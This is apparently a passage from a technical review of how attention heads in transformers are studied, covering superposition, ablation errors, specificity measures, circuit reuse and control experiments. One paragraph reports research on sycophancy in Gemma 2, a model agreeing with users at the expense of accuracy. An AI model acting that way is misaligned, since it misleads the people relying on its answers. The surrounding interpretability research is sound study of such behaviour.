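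Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, had shown how transformers represent such data. They combined five processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into a vocabulary of 432 tokens. Nothing in the tokens indicated that there were five processes. To predict the next token, the model has to track what the sequence so far reveals about the hidden states. Tracking all combinations of states would take $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only $5 \times 2 = 10$. During training, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the activations fell to about 10, and each process had its own subspace, perpendicular to the others.

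One might expect each process to have its own heads as well, but *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* found that this need not happen. Let $P_n$ be the projection onto the subspace of process $n$. What the attention layer adds to that subspace at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{h} \sum_{j \le i} A^{h}_{ij}\; P_n W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, x_j$$

To predict well, the model needs its heads' outputs to add up to the right total for each process, but the heads can divide that total in any way. For example, if two heads must together write $(1,1)$, with one coordinate per process, they can write $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ each, or $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$. In the trained models, some heads served one process alone, some combined with others to serve one, and some contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the processes' spectrum, which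 is the set of eigenvalues that governs how the influence of past tokens fades.

The role of the spectrum is clearest in an earlier study of a single process. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on a process with three hidden states, which moves from its current state to each of the other two with probability $x$. The influence of a token $n$ positions back is proportional to $\zeta^n$, where $\zeta = 1 - 3x$. When $\zeta$ is positive, one head can produce this decay with its attention weights. When $x$ exceeds one third, $\zeta$ is negative and the influence alternates in sign, which one head cannot reproduce because attention weights are never negative.

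Models with one head did worse in this case, while models with two heads learned the predicted solution. The two heads wrote in opposite directions, one for even distances and one for odd. For $\zeta = -0.5$ and a simplified context of three earlier tokens, the arithmetic could be as follows:

| Distance back | Attention of head A, which writes with strength +0.25 | Attention of head B, which writes with strength −0.625 | Combined contribution |
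|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.125 |

The attention patterns look like arbitrary skipping, but the last column is exactly $\zeta^n$. To recover such regularities, *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* introduces effective subspace attention, a single number that combines attention patterns with what the OV circuits write into one subspace. If every head writes to a subspace along the same line, with a signed strength $c^h_n$ for process $n$, a measure of this kind is

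$$E^{n}_{ij} = \sum_{h} A^{h}_{ij}\; c^{h}_{n}$$

The combined column in the table is this sum. It stays the same however the function is split among the heads, but the individual attention patterns change with the split.

These experiments show what training can produce on synthetic data, where researchers know the right computation in advance, but not how often it happens in language models. They also show that an uninterpretable-looking head isn't necessarily evidence of superposition, because heads can share functions even when there is ample room to keep the results apart.

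### Evidence from language models

In real models, the evidence that single heads perform several functions is much stronger than the evidence for superposition across heads. Head 10.2 of GPT-2 small both copies digits and completes web addresses, and *Beyond Components* reports that perpendicular directions inside single heads carry independent computations.

The main quantitative evidence that functions are spread over many heads comes from *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 Anthropic update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on an 18-layer model. They trained a substitute for an attention layer, made of 100,000 features. Each feature moves information between positions using its own weighted combination of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The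 restricted features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

Jermyn and colleagues summarise their findings as significant evidence of attention superposition, but they call this comparison only a moderate reason to believe in it. The comparison shows that features tied to a single head describe the layer less well than features that can draw on several. That would also be true if several heads performed the same understandable function. In GPT-2 small, for example, a feature for copying a name would naturally draw on all three Name Mover heads, even though each head can be understood on its own.

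There are also signs that functions are spread across layers. An autoencoder trained jointly on the heads of layers 4 and 10 needed roughly half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. Some of this reduction may come from duplication, since both layers contain clear induction heads.

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote that they suspected attention superposition but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". This does not contradict the 2025 result, which is an average over many features. They want a specific behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but becomes clear from a few heads together. The heads that determine where to break a line don't qualify, because each is interpretable by itself.

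They would also accept a function hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when it is strongly active. Researchers could easily miss such a function because they usually begin with the texts that activate a head most. The best candidates may come from work on weights instead of heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a 67-million-parameter language model into small pieces, and the pieces in its attention layers typically span several heads.

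### Mixtures and fragments

Packing and spreading distort an ablation in different ways. Let $c_{hf}$ be the amount that head $h$ contributes to function $f$, and $w_f$ the weight of that function in the readout. If the readout is linear and nothing else reacts, zeroing the head lowers it by

$$\sum_f w_f\, c_{hf}$$

When a head contributes to several functions that matter for the readout, the effect of intervening on it mixes those contributions, and they can't be separated using that one number. When other heads contribute to the same function, each $c_{hf}$, the contribution of head $h$ to function $f$, is only part of that function's total.

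A fragment need not be smaller than the whole. Take the two heads that write $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$, where each coordinate is now one function:

| | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads intact | 1 | 1 |
| First head ablated | −1 | 2 |
| Second head ablated | 2 | −1 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 |

On a task that needs only function 1, the first head seems to supply twice as much of the function as the whole layer does, and the second seems to suppress it. On a task that needs only function 2, the heads seem to swap roles. On text where both functions count equally, ablating either head lowers the readout from 2 to 1, so the heads look identical. All these measurements are correct, but none shows how the functions are divided between the heads. No choice of whole heads removes one function and leaves the other unchanged. Ablating both heads removes function 1 completely, but also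 removes function 2.

A negative effect can therefore arise even when no head has the function of suppressing anything. The evidence that head 10.7 is a suppressor is stronger because it also includes where the head attends and what it writes across ordinary text.

Removing a head that holds only part of a function can also have no effect on exactly the prompts a researcher would use. In Anthropic's two-head conditional, the cancelling head writes nothing when "0" has appeared, so zeroing it changes no prediction on any prompt that contains one of the skip-trigrams. Zeroing it causes errors only on sequences without "0", where the model now predicts the answer to a rule that does not apply.

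## What evidence about one head shows about its function

How important a head appears depends on how often the test text calls on each of its functions. Suppose a head has two. Function A occurs on 2% of tokens, and ablating the head raises the model's loss on those tokens by 1.0 nat (the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms). Function B occurs on 10% of tokens and costs 0.3 nats there. On all other tokens, the head does nothing. Over broad text, the average rise in loss is

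$$0.02 \times 1.0 + 0.10 \times 0.3 = 0.05 \text{ nats}$$

The result would be 1.0 nat on prompts written for A and 0.3 nat on prompts written for B. None of these numbers shows that the head has two functions. A head with one function, worth 1.0 nat on 5% of tokens, would have the same average, and prompts for A would give 1.0 nat even if the head did not perform B.

The prompts for A also make A look more than three times as important as B, although B accounts for 60% of the head's contribution to broad text. Looking at the tokens with the largest effects doesn't necessarily help, because the top 1% would all be cases of A. A rare function is even harder to find. If removing it raises the loss by 5 nats on one token in 10,000, the average loss rises by only 0.0005 nats.

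*Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), which edits weight matrices rather than heads, shows that a small change in average loss can hide a large drop in reasoning scores. Across its edits, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on Wikipedia text rose by only 0.05 to 0.22, while scores on reasoning tests fell by 2.0 to 27.4 points. Scores on WinoGrande, a set of short pronoun puzzles, changed by 1.9 points, while scores on tracking references through a long text changed by 11.8.

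### Four tests of a head's role

Prompts that isolate one function avoid the averaging problem, but they don't settle what the head contributes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence that researchers often run together:

| Test | Procedure | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Zero the head's output and measure the damage | The behaviour depends on that output |
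| Decodability | Train a classifier to identify the task from the output | The output contains information about the task |
| Same-prompt repair | Ablate the head, then restore its normal output at some token positions | The output matters at those positions |
| Cross-prompt transfer | Put the output into a prompt that asks for a different computation | The output can carry the request into a new context |

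Quirke applied them to instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with 25 items for each, and factual questions served as a control. For each task, Quirke looked for heads whose ablation damaged that task more than any other. The five best heads formed a clearly selective set in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, counting the factual questions as a task.

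A simple classifier could identify the task from the outputs of the selected heads in 76% to 93% of cases. Randomly chosen heads from the same layers did as well or better, so this accuracy does not distinguish the selected heads from others. Information about the task is apparently easy to find in many heads, including ones that the screen did not select.

Same-prompt repair also shows only where a head's output matters, not what information it carries. Quirke zeroed a head at every position and then restored its output either in the prompt or in the answer. Restoring it in the prompt leaves the head ablated only in the answer, so a repair of 82% means that ablating it in the answer alone would have done 18% of the damage of ablating it everywhere.

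The most instructive case is Qwen's arithmetic with clock times. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on any other task. Restoring the output of the leading head, head 0.0, repaired 82% of the damage when done in the prompt and 6% when done in the answer. Quirke then copied the head's output from a prompt asking for a time some hours later into a matched prompt asking for a time some hours earlier.

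The patch raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.209, making that answer more than three times as probable. This rise alone does not show that the patch transferred addition, because the corresponding rise was 1.338 when the source prompt asked for the same computation as the target. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely. The patch had moved general information about the source prompt, which is unsurprising for a head in the first layer, since it can read only the tokens and their positions.

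Other heads failed in different ways:

| Model and task | Head | Share of damage repaired from the prompt | Change in log-probability of the source's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | 8.1 | 0.95 | +0.126 |

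For Mistral's comparison head, a control patch that kept the same relation shifted the margin between the two answers slightly more than the real patch did (0.279 versus 0.236). Two sets of five heads in Mistral also failed, bringing the total to eight failures out of eight. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and mostly reports single estimates without confidence intervals.

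A head with a nearly constant output could produce the pattern in Llama's head 0.5 and Mistral's 25.12. Zeroing such a head can do damage that restoring it repairs completely. Copying its output to another prompt changes almost nothing, because the head's output on that prompt was already nearly the same. Small variations around the constant would be enough for a classifier to identify the task. Mean ablation would help test this explanation, since it leaves the constant in place.

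### What a failed transfer leaves open

A failed transfer is informative only if the method would have detected a real transfer. Quirke therefore tested the method on two states known to carry a task. The first was a function vector, a direction averaged from examples of a task. Adding it to the residual stream makes a model perform that task. The vector raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 in a Qwen prompt that did not specify which comparison to make. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, the success rate with the same vector was zero.

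For the second control, Quirke trained a two-layer transformer to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. All three training runs learned the task perfectly, but only one concentrated the choice of operation in a compact state at the instruction's position. In that run, the intervention raised the rate of source answers from 0.04 to 0.94, while the best random control of the same size reached 0.33. The other two runs don't test the method's sensitivity, because they had no such state to detect.

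Both controls changed the residual stream rather than a head's output, so neither shows that patching a head in a large model could override an explicit request, which the transfer test requires. Suppose ten heads each pass the requested operation to later layers. Patching one of them from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt leaves nine that still carry the subtraction request, so the answer may not change even though the patched head does carry the addition request. Patching the top five heads together makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Quirke therefore treats the results as a failure to confirm a portable state in these heads, not as proof that none exists.

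A second reason for caution about the failures is that a head's output contains only the result of its computation, while the computation itself is in the weights. If a researcher patches a Name Mover's output from a sentence about Mary into one about Alice, "Mary" becomes more likely, but the patch does not transfer the copying operation. The fourth test is therefore suited to the claim that a head selects which computation the model performs. A head that performs one step of the computation could fail the test and still have the function its label describes.

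The gap between readable and usable information also appears outside attention heads. Quirke found a direction in Qwen's residual stream that clearly distinguished addition from subtraction inside expressions such as $(a \pm b) \times c$. Adding that direction never produced the answer for the other operation, in 32 trials from addition to subtraction and 32 from subtraction to addition. This makes a success rate above about 11% unlikely, although the intervention hardly affected the model in one of the two sets of trials.

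### Two meanings of specificity

Before asking what a head does for a task, a researcher usually wants to know that it does something for that task in particular. Quirke's screen measures this by ablating one head and comparing tasks. If $\Delta_f(h)$ is the damage to task $f$ from ablating head $h$, the score for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A(h) - \max_{f \neq A} \Delta_f(h)$$

This score is high if the head matters especially to $A$, but also if $A$ is simply a fragile task that suffers from any damage. Li and Subramani instead keep the task fixed and compare ablations. With $\Delta_A^B$ as the loss of accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, and $n$ as the number of tasks, their specificity gap is

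$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

The two measures can disagree completely. Imagine two circuits with these effects:

| | Accuracy lost on task A | Accuracy lost on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the circuit for A | 50 points | 5 points |
| Ablate the circuit for B | 50 points | 5 points |

The circuit for A scores 45 on the first measure, which makes it look highly specific. The gap on the second measure is zero, because ablating the other circuit harms task A just as much. A single table of how each ablation affects each task gives both measures and shows whether a circuit scores high on the first only because its task is fragile.

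A head can also shift the probabilities for one task more than for others without being specific to that task in the answers the model gives. Head 23.12, Quirke's leading head for arithmetic in Qwen, passed the screen on log-probability. But when Quirke had the model write out answers, ablating the head damaged the answers to 9.2% of the arithmetic prompts and 10.0% of the prompts in the worst-affected control task, mostly involving clock times. Huang's copying heads also looked selective until a comparison with random heads weakened the evidence.

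### Components that every task needs

Li and Subramani applied their measure to five models on six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and easy and hard school science questions. They used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which use gradients to estimate the effects of patching instead of patching each component separately. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of heads and MLP blocks with the highest estimates. The task's circuit consisted of the components that were in this top 10% for at least half the examples.

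Ablating a task's own circuit harmed performance on that task only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP. The result held when Li and Subramani used mean ablation instead of zero ablation, which gave gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points.

The average of 5.4 comes entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gaps were 13.1 and 13.7. In the two Llama models and the Qwen model, the gaps ranged from −1.0 to 1.1. RelP's circuits also had little more effect than a random set with the same number and types of components. The difference was only 11% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 56% for EAP-IG. A small gap for RelP may therefore partly reflect circuits that were not very important.

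The lack of specificity should not be attributed to attention heads. The circuits also contained MLP blocks, which are far larger units with thousands of neurons each. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Of the three heads, one (4.10) attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attended to words relevant to each task.

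Removing many MLP blocks may also leave a model too damaged to do any of the tasks. The gap would then be small even if the heads in each circuit were quite specialised. Testing the heads alone would require ablating only the heads in each circuit and recalculating the gap.

Ablating components that were in one task's circuit but not another's usually harmed other tasks about as much as the task whose circuit they came from. Addition was the exception. Ablating the components exclusive to its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Some specialised components therefore exist, but membership of a circuit does not identify them.

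The circuit found for a task also depends on the method used to find it. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 0 means no shared components and 1 means identical circuits. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. If the same head appears in the circuits for addition and science questions, the method may be the reason rather than the tasks.

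### When reuse reveals a function

Overlap between circuits can also be evidence that a head has a general function. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares indirect object identification with a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 medium. In the second task, the model might be given a text that lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then have to name the colour of the pencil. Both tasks require the model to choose one item from the text and copy it.

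Of the 32 heads most important for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both. If each task's heads were chosen at random from the model's 384, the two sets would share about two. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word, and late heads copy the answer. Heads 15.14 and 16.15 copy names in one task and colours in the other, so "Name Mover" seems too narrow a label, and a broader description, such as "a head that copies the item it attends to", seems to fit better.

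The circuits differ mainly in how they select what to copy. In indirect object identification, three inhibition heads (the counterpart of GPT-2 small's S-Inhibition heads) steer the later heads away from the repeated name. In the coloured-objects task, other heads collect information about the object in the question and direct the later heads to its colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to random heads had no effect.

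GPT-2 medium named the right colour about half the time. Its three inhibition heads were active but attended to right and wrong colours alike, so they did not help. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and a negative head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no correct answer became wrong.

This increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimenters gave the heads information about which colours were wrong. The negative head directly lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, and changing it alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The inhibition heads provide better evidence. Changing them alone raised accuracy to 81.5%. If they work as they do in the circuit for names, they should turn the copying heads away from the wrong colours. The copying heads' attention to those colours did fall, by 8.7 percentage points on average,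 and their contribution to the logits roughly tripled.

Li and Subramani object that an overlap between two circuits may only show that every task needs the same components. They found substantial overlap even between addition and science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common. The objection applies to the 78% overlap taken alone, but it is much weaker against the experiment on the inhibition heads, where knowing the heads' role with names made it possible to predict correctly what would happen with colours.

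The two studies are also compatible because they examined different components. Merullo and colleagues patched only heads, whereas most of the shared components in Li and Subramani's case study were MLP blocks. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) studied circuits for editing strings of text. Li and Subramani report that this study found overlapping circuits for similar operations, and that these circuits could be combined into more complex ones. This is also evidence for reusable functions, at least among related tasks.

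A head that belongs to several circuits might do the same thing in all of them, as 15.14 and 16.15 appear to, or something different in each, as a polysemantic head would. The number of circuits that contain a head therefore doesn't establish its function. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing what the head attends to and writes in each task, then checking whether a description from one task predicts its effects in another.

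### Controlling behaviour by suppressing heads

Some researchers regard successful control of a model as confirmation that they have understood a head. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for heads associated with a subject by checking how well the unembedding directions of relevant words could reconstruct each head's output. They then multiplied the outputs of the best-matching heads by −1. In Mistral-7B, doing this to 32 heads associated with offensive words, about 3% of the total, cut the number of toxic replies by 34% on one set of prompts and 51% on another. Doing it to random heads from the same layers raised the number by 13% on the first set and cut it by 5% on the second.

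Kadem and Zheng present this drop of 34% to 51% as a practical success for interpretability and suggest that undesirable behaviour may be localised in specific heads. The drop is good evidence that changing these heads reduces toxicity, but it does not establish that their function is to produce toxic text.

The selection rule itself makes some reduction likely. Let $u_w$ be the unembedding direction of an offensive word. Ignoring normalisation, reversing the sign of a head with output $h$ has a direct effect on the word's logit of

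$$u_w \cdot (-h) - u_w \cdot h = -2\,u_w \cdot h$$

Basile and colleagues chose heads whose outputs lined up with such directions. Reversing a head that was raising the logits of offensive words must directly lower those logits, whatever the head does on other text. A head that copies any word from its context would also copy offensive words. It could therefore rank highly for toxicity, and reversing it could reduce toxicity, even though its function is copying.

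The intervention also reduced the frequency of offensive words that Basile and colleagues had not used to select heads, to 0.72 and 0.56 of the original values. The heads evidently affect more offensive language than the words used to select them. They may specialize in offensive language, but general copying heads would have the same effect. Reversing the same heads on harmless prompts would help distinguish these explanations, because it should disrupt ordinary copying if that is what the heads do.

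The toxicity experiment measured only toxicity, using a classifier and word counts. A model that gives evasive or incoherent replies would also score well on both measures. Reversing random heads did not have the same effect, which is some evidence against this possibility, but the selected heads might be more important to the model in general.

Other experiments by Basile and colleagues did measure side effects. They selected heads associated with country names and tested the model on trivia questions. Reversing eight or more of these heads clearly harmed performance on questions whose answers were countries. Performance on other questions also got worse, though more gradually. Kadem and Zheng overstate the result when they describe accuracy on other questions as preserved.

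In a model that writes captions for images, Basile and colleagues reversed 32 heads for each type of word:

| Target | Target words remaining | Caption quality remaining | Caption quality with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 14% | 80% | 98% |
| Sentiments | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Quantities | 9% | 81% | 98% |

The quality score compares captions with human-written ones, so some of the loss for colours and quantities is unavoidable if the human captions mention them. The sentiment heads come closest to giving control without side effects. In some other models, reversing many heads seriously damaged the captions, and Basile and colleagues left out settings in which the score fell by at least half.

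Reversing a head's output, by replacing $h$ with $-h$, moves it twice as far as ablating it to zero and may result in a vector that the head never normally produces. In Gemma 3 12B, reversing 32 random heads reduced accuracy on traffic signs to a median of 41% of its original value. Such an effect can be useful for controlling a model but a poor guide to how the model normally works. For example, ROME edits changed facts in layers where the model did not seem to store them.

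Suppression is less useful when an unwanted behaviour shares its heads with other behaviours. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They used 948 situations and personas designed to produce agreement out of warmth, a wish for approval, or fear of conflict. A classifier using the residual stream from layer 14 onward could distinguish the three forms perfectly, but the forms mostly relied on the same heads.

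Of the 96 heads Jain and colleagues tested, 26 affected the warm form of sycophancy at least 1.5 times as much as the average of the other two forms. No head was selective for either of the others. All six heads listed individually for layer 22 affected the warm form most, so some of this imbalance may exist because that form is easier to disturb. This explanation is less plausible for the most selective head, which had a ratio of 3.68. Ablating the ten leading heads together produced only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of ablating a full layer, so even the selective heads give little separate control over one form of sycophancy.

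## Controls for head interventions

Performance can drop after an ablation for many reasons besides the loss of the head's function, and simple checks can detect most of them. The most basic reason is a coding error.

### Ablating the wrong thing

In common GPT-2 software, an attention layer returns 768 numbers for each position. Twelve heads of 64 numbers each also make 768, so it is tempting to remove head 0 by zeroing the first 64 numbers of the returned vector. But that vector comes out of the output projection, which has already mixed the heads, and each of its numbers is a sum over all twelve. Take two heads that each compute one number and write to a residual stream of width two:

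$$W_O^1 r^1 = (1,2), \qquad W_O^2 r^2 = (3,1), \qquad \text{layer output} = (4,3)$$

Ablating the first head should leave $(3,1)$. Zeroing the first number of the output instead gives $(0,3)$, which removes more of the second head's contribution than of the first head's.

To see how much this error matters, Huang ran a faulty and a correct version on every head of GPT-2 small. Each prompt had four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. The effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five again did not overlap. The faulty version still changes the logits, so its results can look plausible.

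The correct version zeroes the head's slice of the projection's input. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as a gate $\xi_h$ on each head's own term, with $\xi_h = 0$ for the ablated head and 1 for the rest:

$$\sum_{h} \xi_h\, W_O^{h}\, r_i^{h}$$

The formula can also be used to test the intervention, because the layer's output must change by exactly $-W_O^h r_i^h$. Huang's code automatically checks that only the chosen slice of the input changes and that removing the intervention restores the original output.

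In many newer models, attention heads share keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has eight sets for 32 heads, so changing one set affects four heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) avoided this by patching each head's output just before the projection.

### Metrics with no room to move

Huang used small additions as the control task, but GPT-2 small's accuracy on them was already zero. Since that accuracy could not fall further, any damage to copying would have looked specific to copying if Huang had compared accuracies.

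Addition isn't a good control task, even though log-probability can still fall. The average of −7.44 corresponds to a probability of about 0.06% for the right answer. A model that never adds correctly may have no mechanism for addition that an ablation could damage, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the copying heads also support other skills. A control task the model can do would be more informative.

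Log-probability also changes when a model becomes more or less confident. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* gives an example from an image classifier that combines attention with another kind of sequence-processing layer. Ablating one of its attention blocks lowered accuracy by 0.23 percentage points but raised the average probability of the right class. The study therefore also recorded the right class's rank among all classes, which stays the same when every logit grows or shrinks by the same factor. In a language model, the rank would help distinguish lost information from a change in the final normalisation.

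### Heads selected for their scores

If none of a model's 144 heads had any effect and the measured differences were pure noise, the largest difference would still average about 2.6 standard errors above zero. A researcher who picks the top head and reports its effect as measured on the same prompts used to pick it will therefore overstate that effect.

Huang split 200 copying prompts in half, chose the top five heads on one half and measured them on the other. Wessel instead set a stricter threshold for significance by randomly flipping the signs of the prompt pairs' scores 5,000 times and recording the highest average of any head each time. A head counted as significant only if its actual average exceeded 95% of these maxima, which was true of 29 of the 208 heads in Gemma 2 2B.

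Researchers may also keep adding prompts until a result looks clear, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that remain valid no matter how often researchers check the results. These intervals apply to an average over a stated set of prompts and interventions, so changing the prompts or the interventions changes the quantity being estimated.

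Huang then compared the selected heads with 1,000 random sets of five. A second comparison used 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer, but none of the selected ones. This matters because everything after an early head can depend on it. The table gives average losses of log-probability in nats, with each head ablated alone:

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
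| Copying, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Copying, other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Copying minus addition, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Copying minus addition, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |

In both models, no random or layer-matched set harmed copying as much as the selected heads did. The resulting p-value of 0.001 is the lowest that 1,000 draws can give.

The five heads in GPT-2 small with the largest ablation effects on one half of the data were almost certain to beat 1,000 random sets of five on the other half, because the ranking of heads was almost the same in both halves (a correlation of 0.974) and there are about 481 million ways to choose five heads from 144. The comparison therefore shows little more than that the top heads' effect is reproducible and much larger than an ordinary head's. The test is harder if researchers choose heads by something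 other than the ablation effect. *Start Making Sense(s)* selected heads with a separate index of how they respond to ambiguous words, and paired each with a lower-scoring head from the same layer.

Huang did not select heads for specificity, so the comparison with addition is a more meaningful test, and GPT-2 small did not clearly pass it. The selected heads' margin fell within the middle 90% (−0.130 to 0.163) of the margins for random sets (p = 0.078). In the larger rerun that Huang had committed to in advance, the margin shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). DistilGPT2 passed (p = 0.001), so the result may differ between models.

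Another reason for caution is that three of the five heads listed for GPT-2 small are in layer 0 and cannot be induction heads, because they have no earlier head to read from. The list also omits heads 5.1 and 5.5, which do behave as induction heads. Huang used only zero ablation, so part of the effect may come from removing a constant that later layers rely on. Huang calls mean ablation and resampling natural checks but did not run either.

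### Damage that any change of that size would do

Some places in a network are fragile, and any large enough change there does damage. A size-matched null measures this by making an equally large but arbitrary change at the same place. The MambaVision study first mean-ablated a block, which adds $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream, where $x$ is the block's output and $\bar{x}$ its average. It then ran the model again with one of two altered versions of $\Delta$:

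$$\text{shuffled: } \Pi\Delta, \qquad\qquad \text{sign-flipped: } S\Delta$$

$\Pi$ randomly reorders the entries of $\Delta$, and $S$ flips the signs of about half of them, chosen at random. Both preserve the norm of $\Delta$ but remove its relation to what the block computed. The content effect is the accuracy under the null minus the accuracy under the real ablation, so it is positive if the real ablation lowers accuracy more.

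The most damaging single ablation in the smallest MambaVision model lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points. A standard analysis would call that block the most important in the model. But shuffled changes of the same size cost 1.29 points on average, and sign-flipped ones cost 1.35. The large drop therefore does not show that the model needed what this block computes. The study repeated the test on two classifiers that use only attention, with ten shuffles per block and 50,000 images:

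| Model | Average damage per block (points) | Blocks with a significant content effect | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

The content share compares the typical size of the content effects with that of the damage. It is 0 if the null reproduces the damage of every block, and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage.

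Single-block tests also understated the blocks' combined effect. Ablating all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T lowered performance by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled changes that kept the blocks' perturbations aligned with one another. A block whose ablation has no more effect than its null control may still carry content that other blocks can supply in its absence.

A null based on a single shuffle can be unreliable. In one Swin-T block, the apparent content effect fell from 1.65 points with one shuffle to 0.32 with ten. Shuffling can also move large values into entries that are normally small. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, this caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with only 1.4 for the real ablation.

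The method carries over to attention heads, but the numerical results do not. Content effects were large in DeiT-Small, whose plain stack of layers is the most like a language model's, so there is no basis for assuming that most head ablations merely reveal fragile places. The experimenter must also choose whether to shuffle the 64 numbers that a GPT-2 small head computes or the 768 it projects them to. Shuffling the 768 keeps the length of the change but takes it outside the subspace that the head can write to, which tests whether that subspace matters. Shuffling the 64 tests whether the particular content within the subspace matters, but it alters the length of the change after projection, so the experimenter must rescale it.

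*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) shows how much the choice of size measure can matter when matching control heads. Ablating head 26.28 of Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating other heads with similarly large activations, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads whose output projections had a similar norm. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) applies size matching to autoencoder features. It removes random features until the total change to the activation has the same norm as the change under study, because removing an equal number of features could change the activation by a very different amount.

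Size matching is a much easier test to pass when an intervention improves performance. Wessel added a vector built from the outputs of the 29 heads to prompts without examples, and accuracy on one rule rose from 1% to 86%. A random vector of the same length gave 0%. That rules out a general effect of adding a large vector, but a random vector was unlikely to produce right answers anyway. The control matters more for ablations, because random changes often cause damage.

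### Distance from normal activations

A distance check asks whether an intervention has taken the model outside its usual range. The Mahalanobis distance of an activation $a$ from a set of normal activations with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is

$$D(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (a-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance $D$ measures distance from the mean in standard deviations and accounts for correlations. Suppose two heads' outputs are single numbers with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but $D$ is 1.0 for the first and 4.5 for the second, because the two outputs rarely differ that much.

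Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, built this check into a software library for reward models, which score answers and help to train language models. The library patches whole attention layers and MLPs. It flags a patched activation if $D$ is above 2, then classifies it by the patch's effect on the difference between two answers' scores. An effect below 10% of the original difference counts as harmless, and a larger one as pernicious. The library also reports a reliability score and gives a warning if it falls below 0.7:

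$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of pernicious components}}{\text{number of components}}$$

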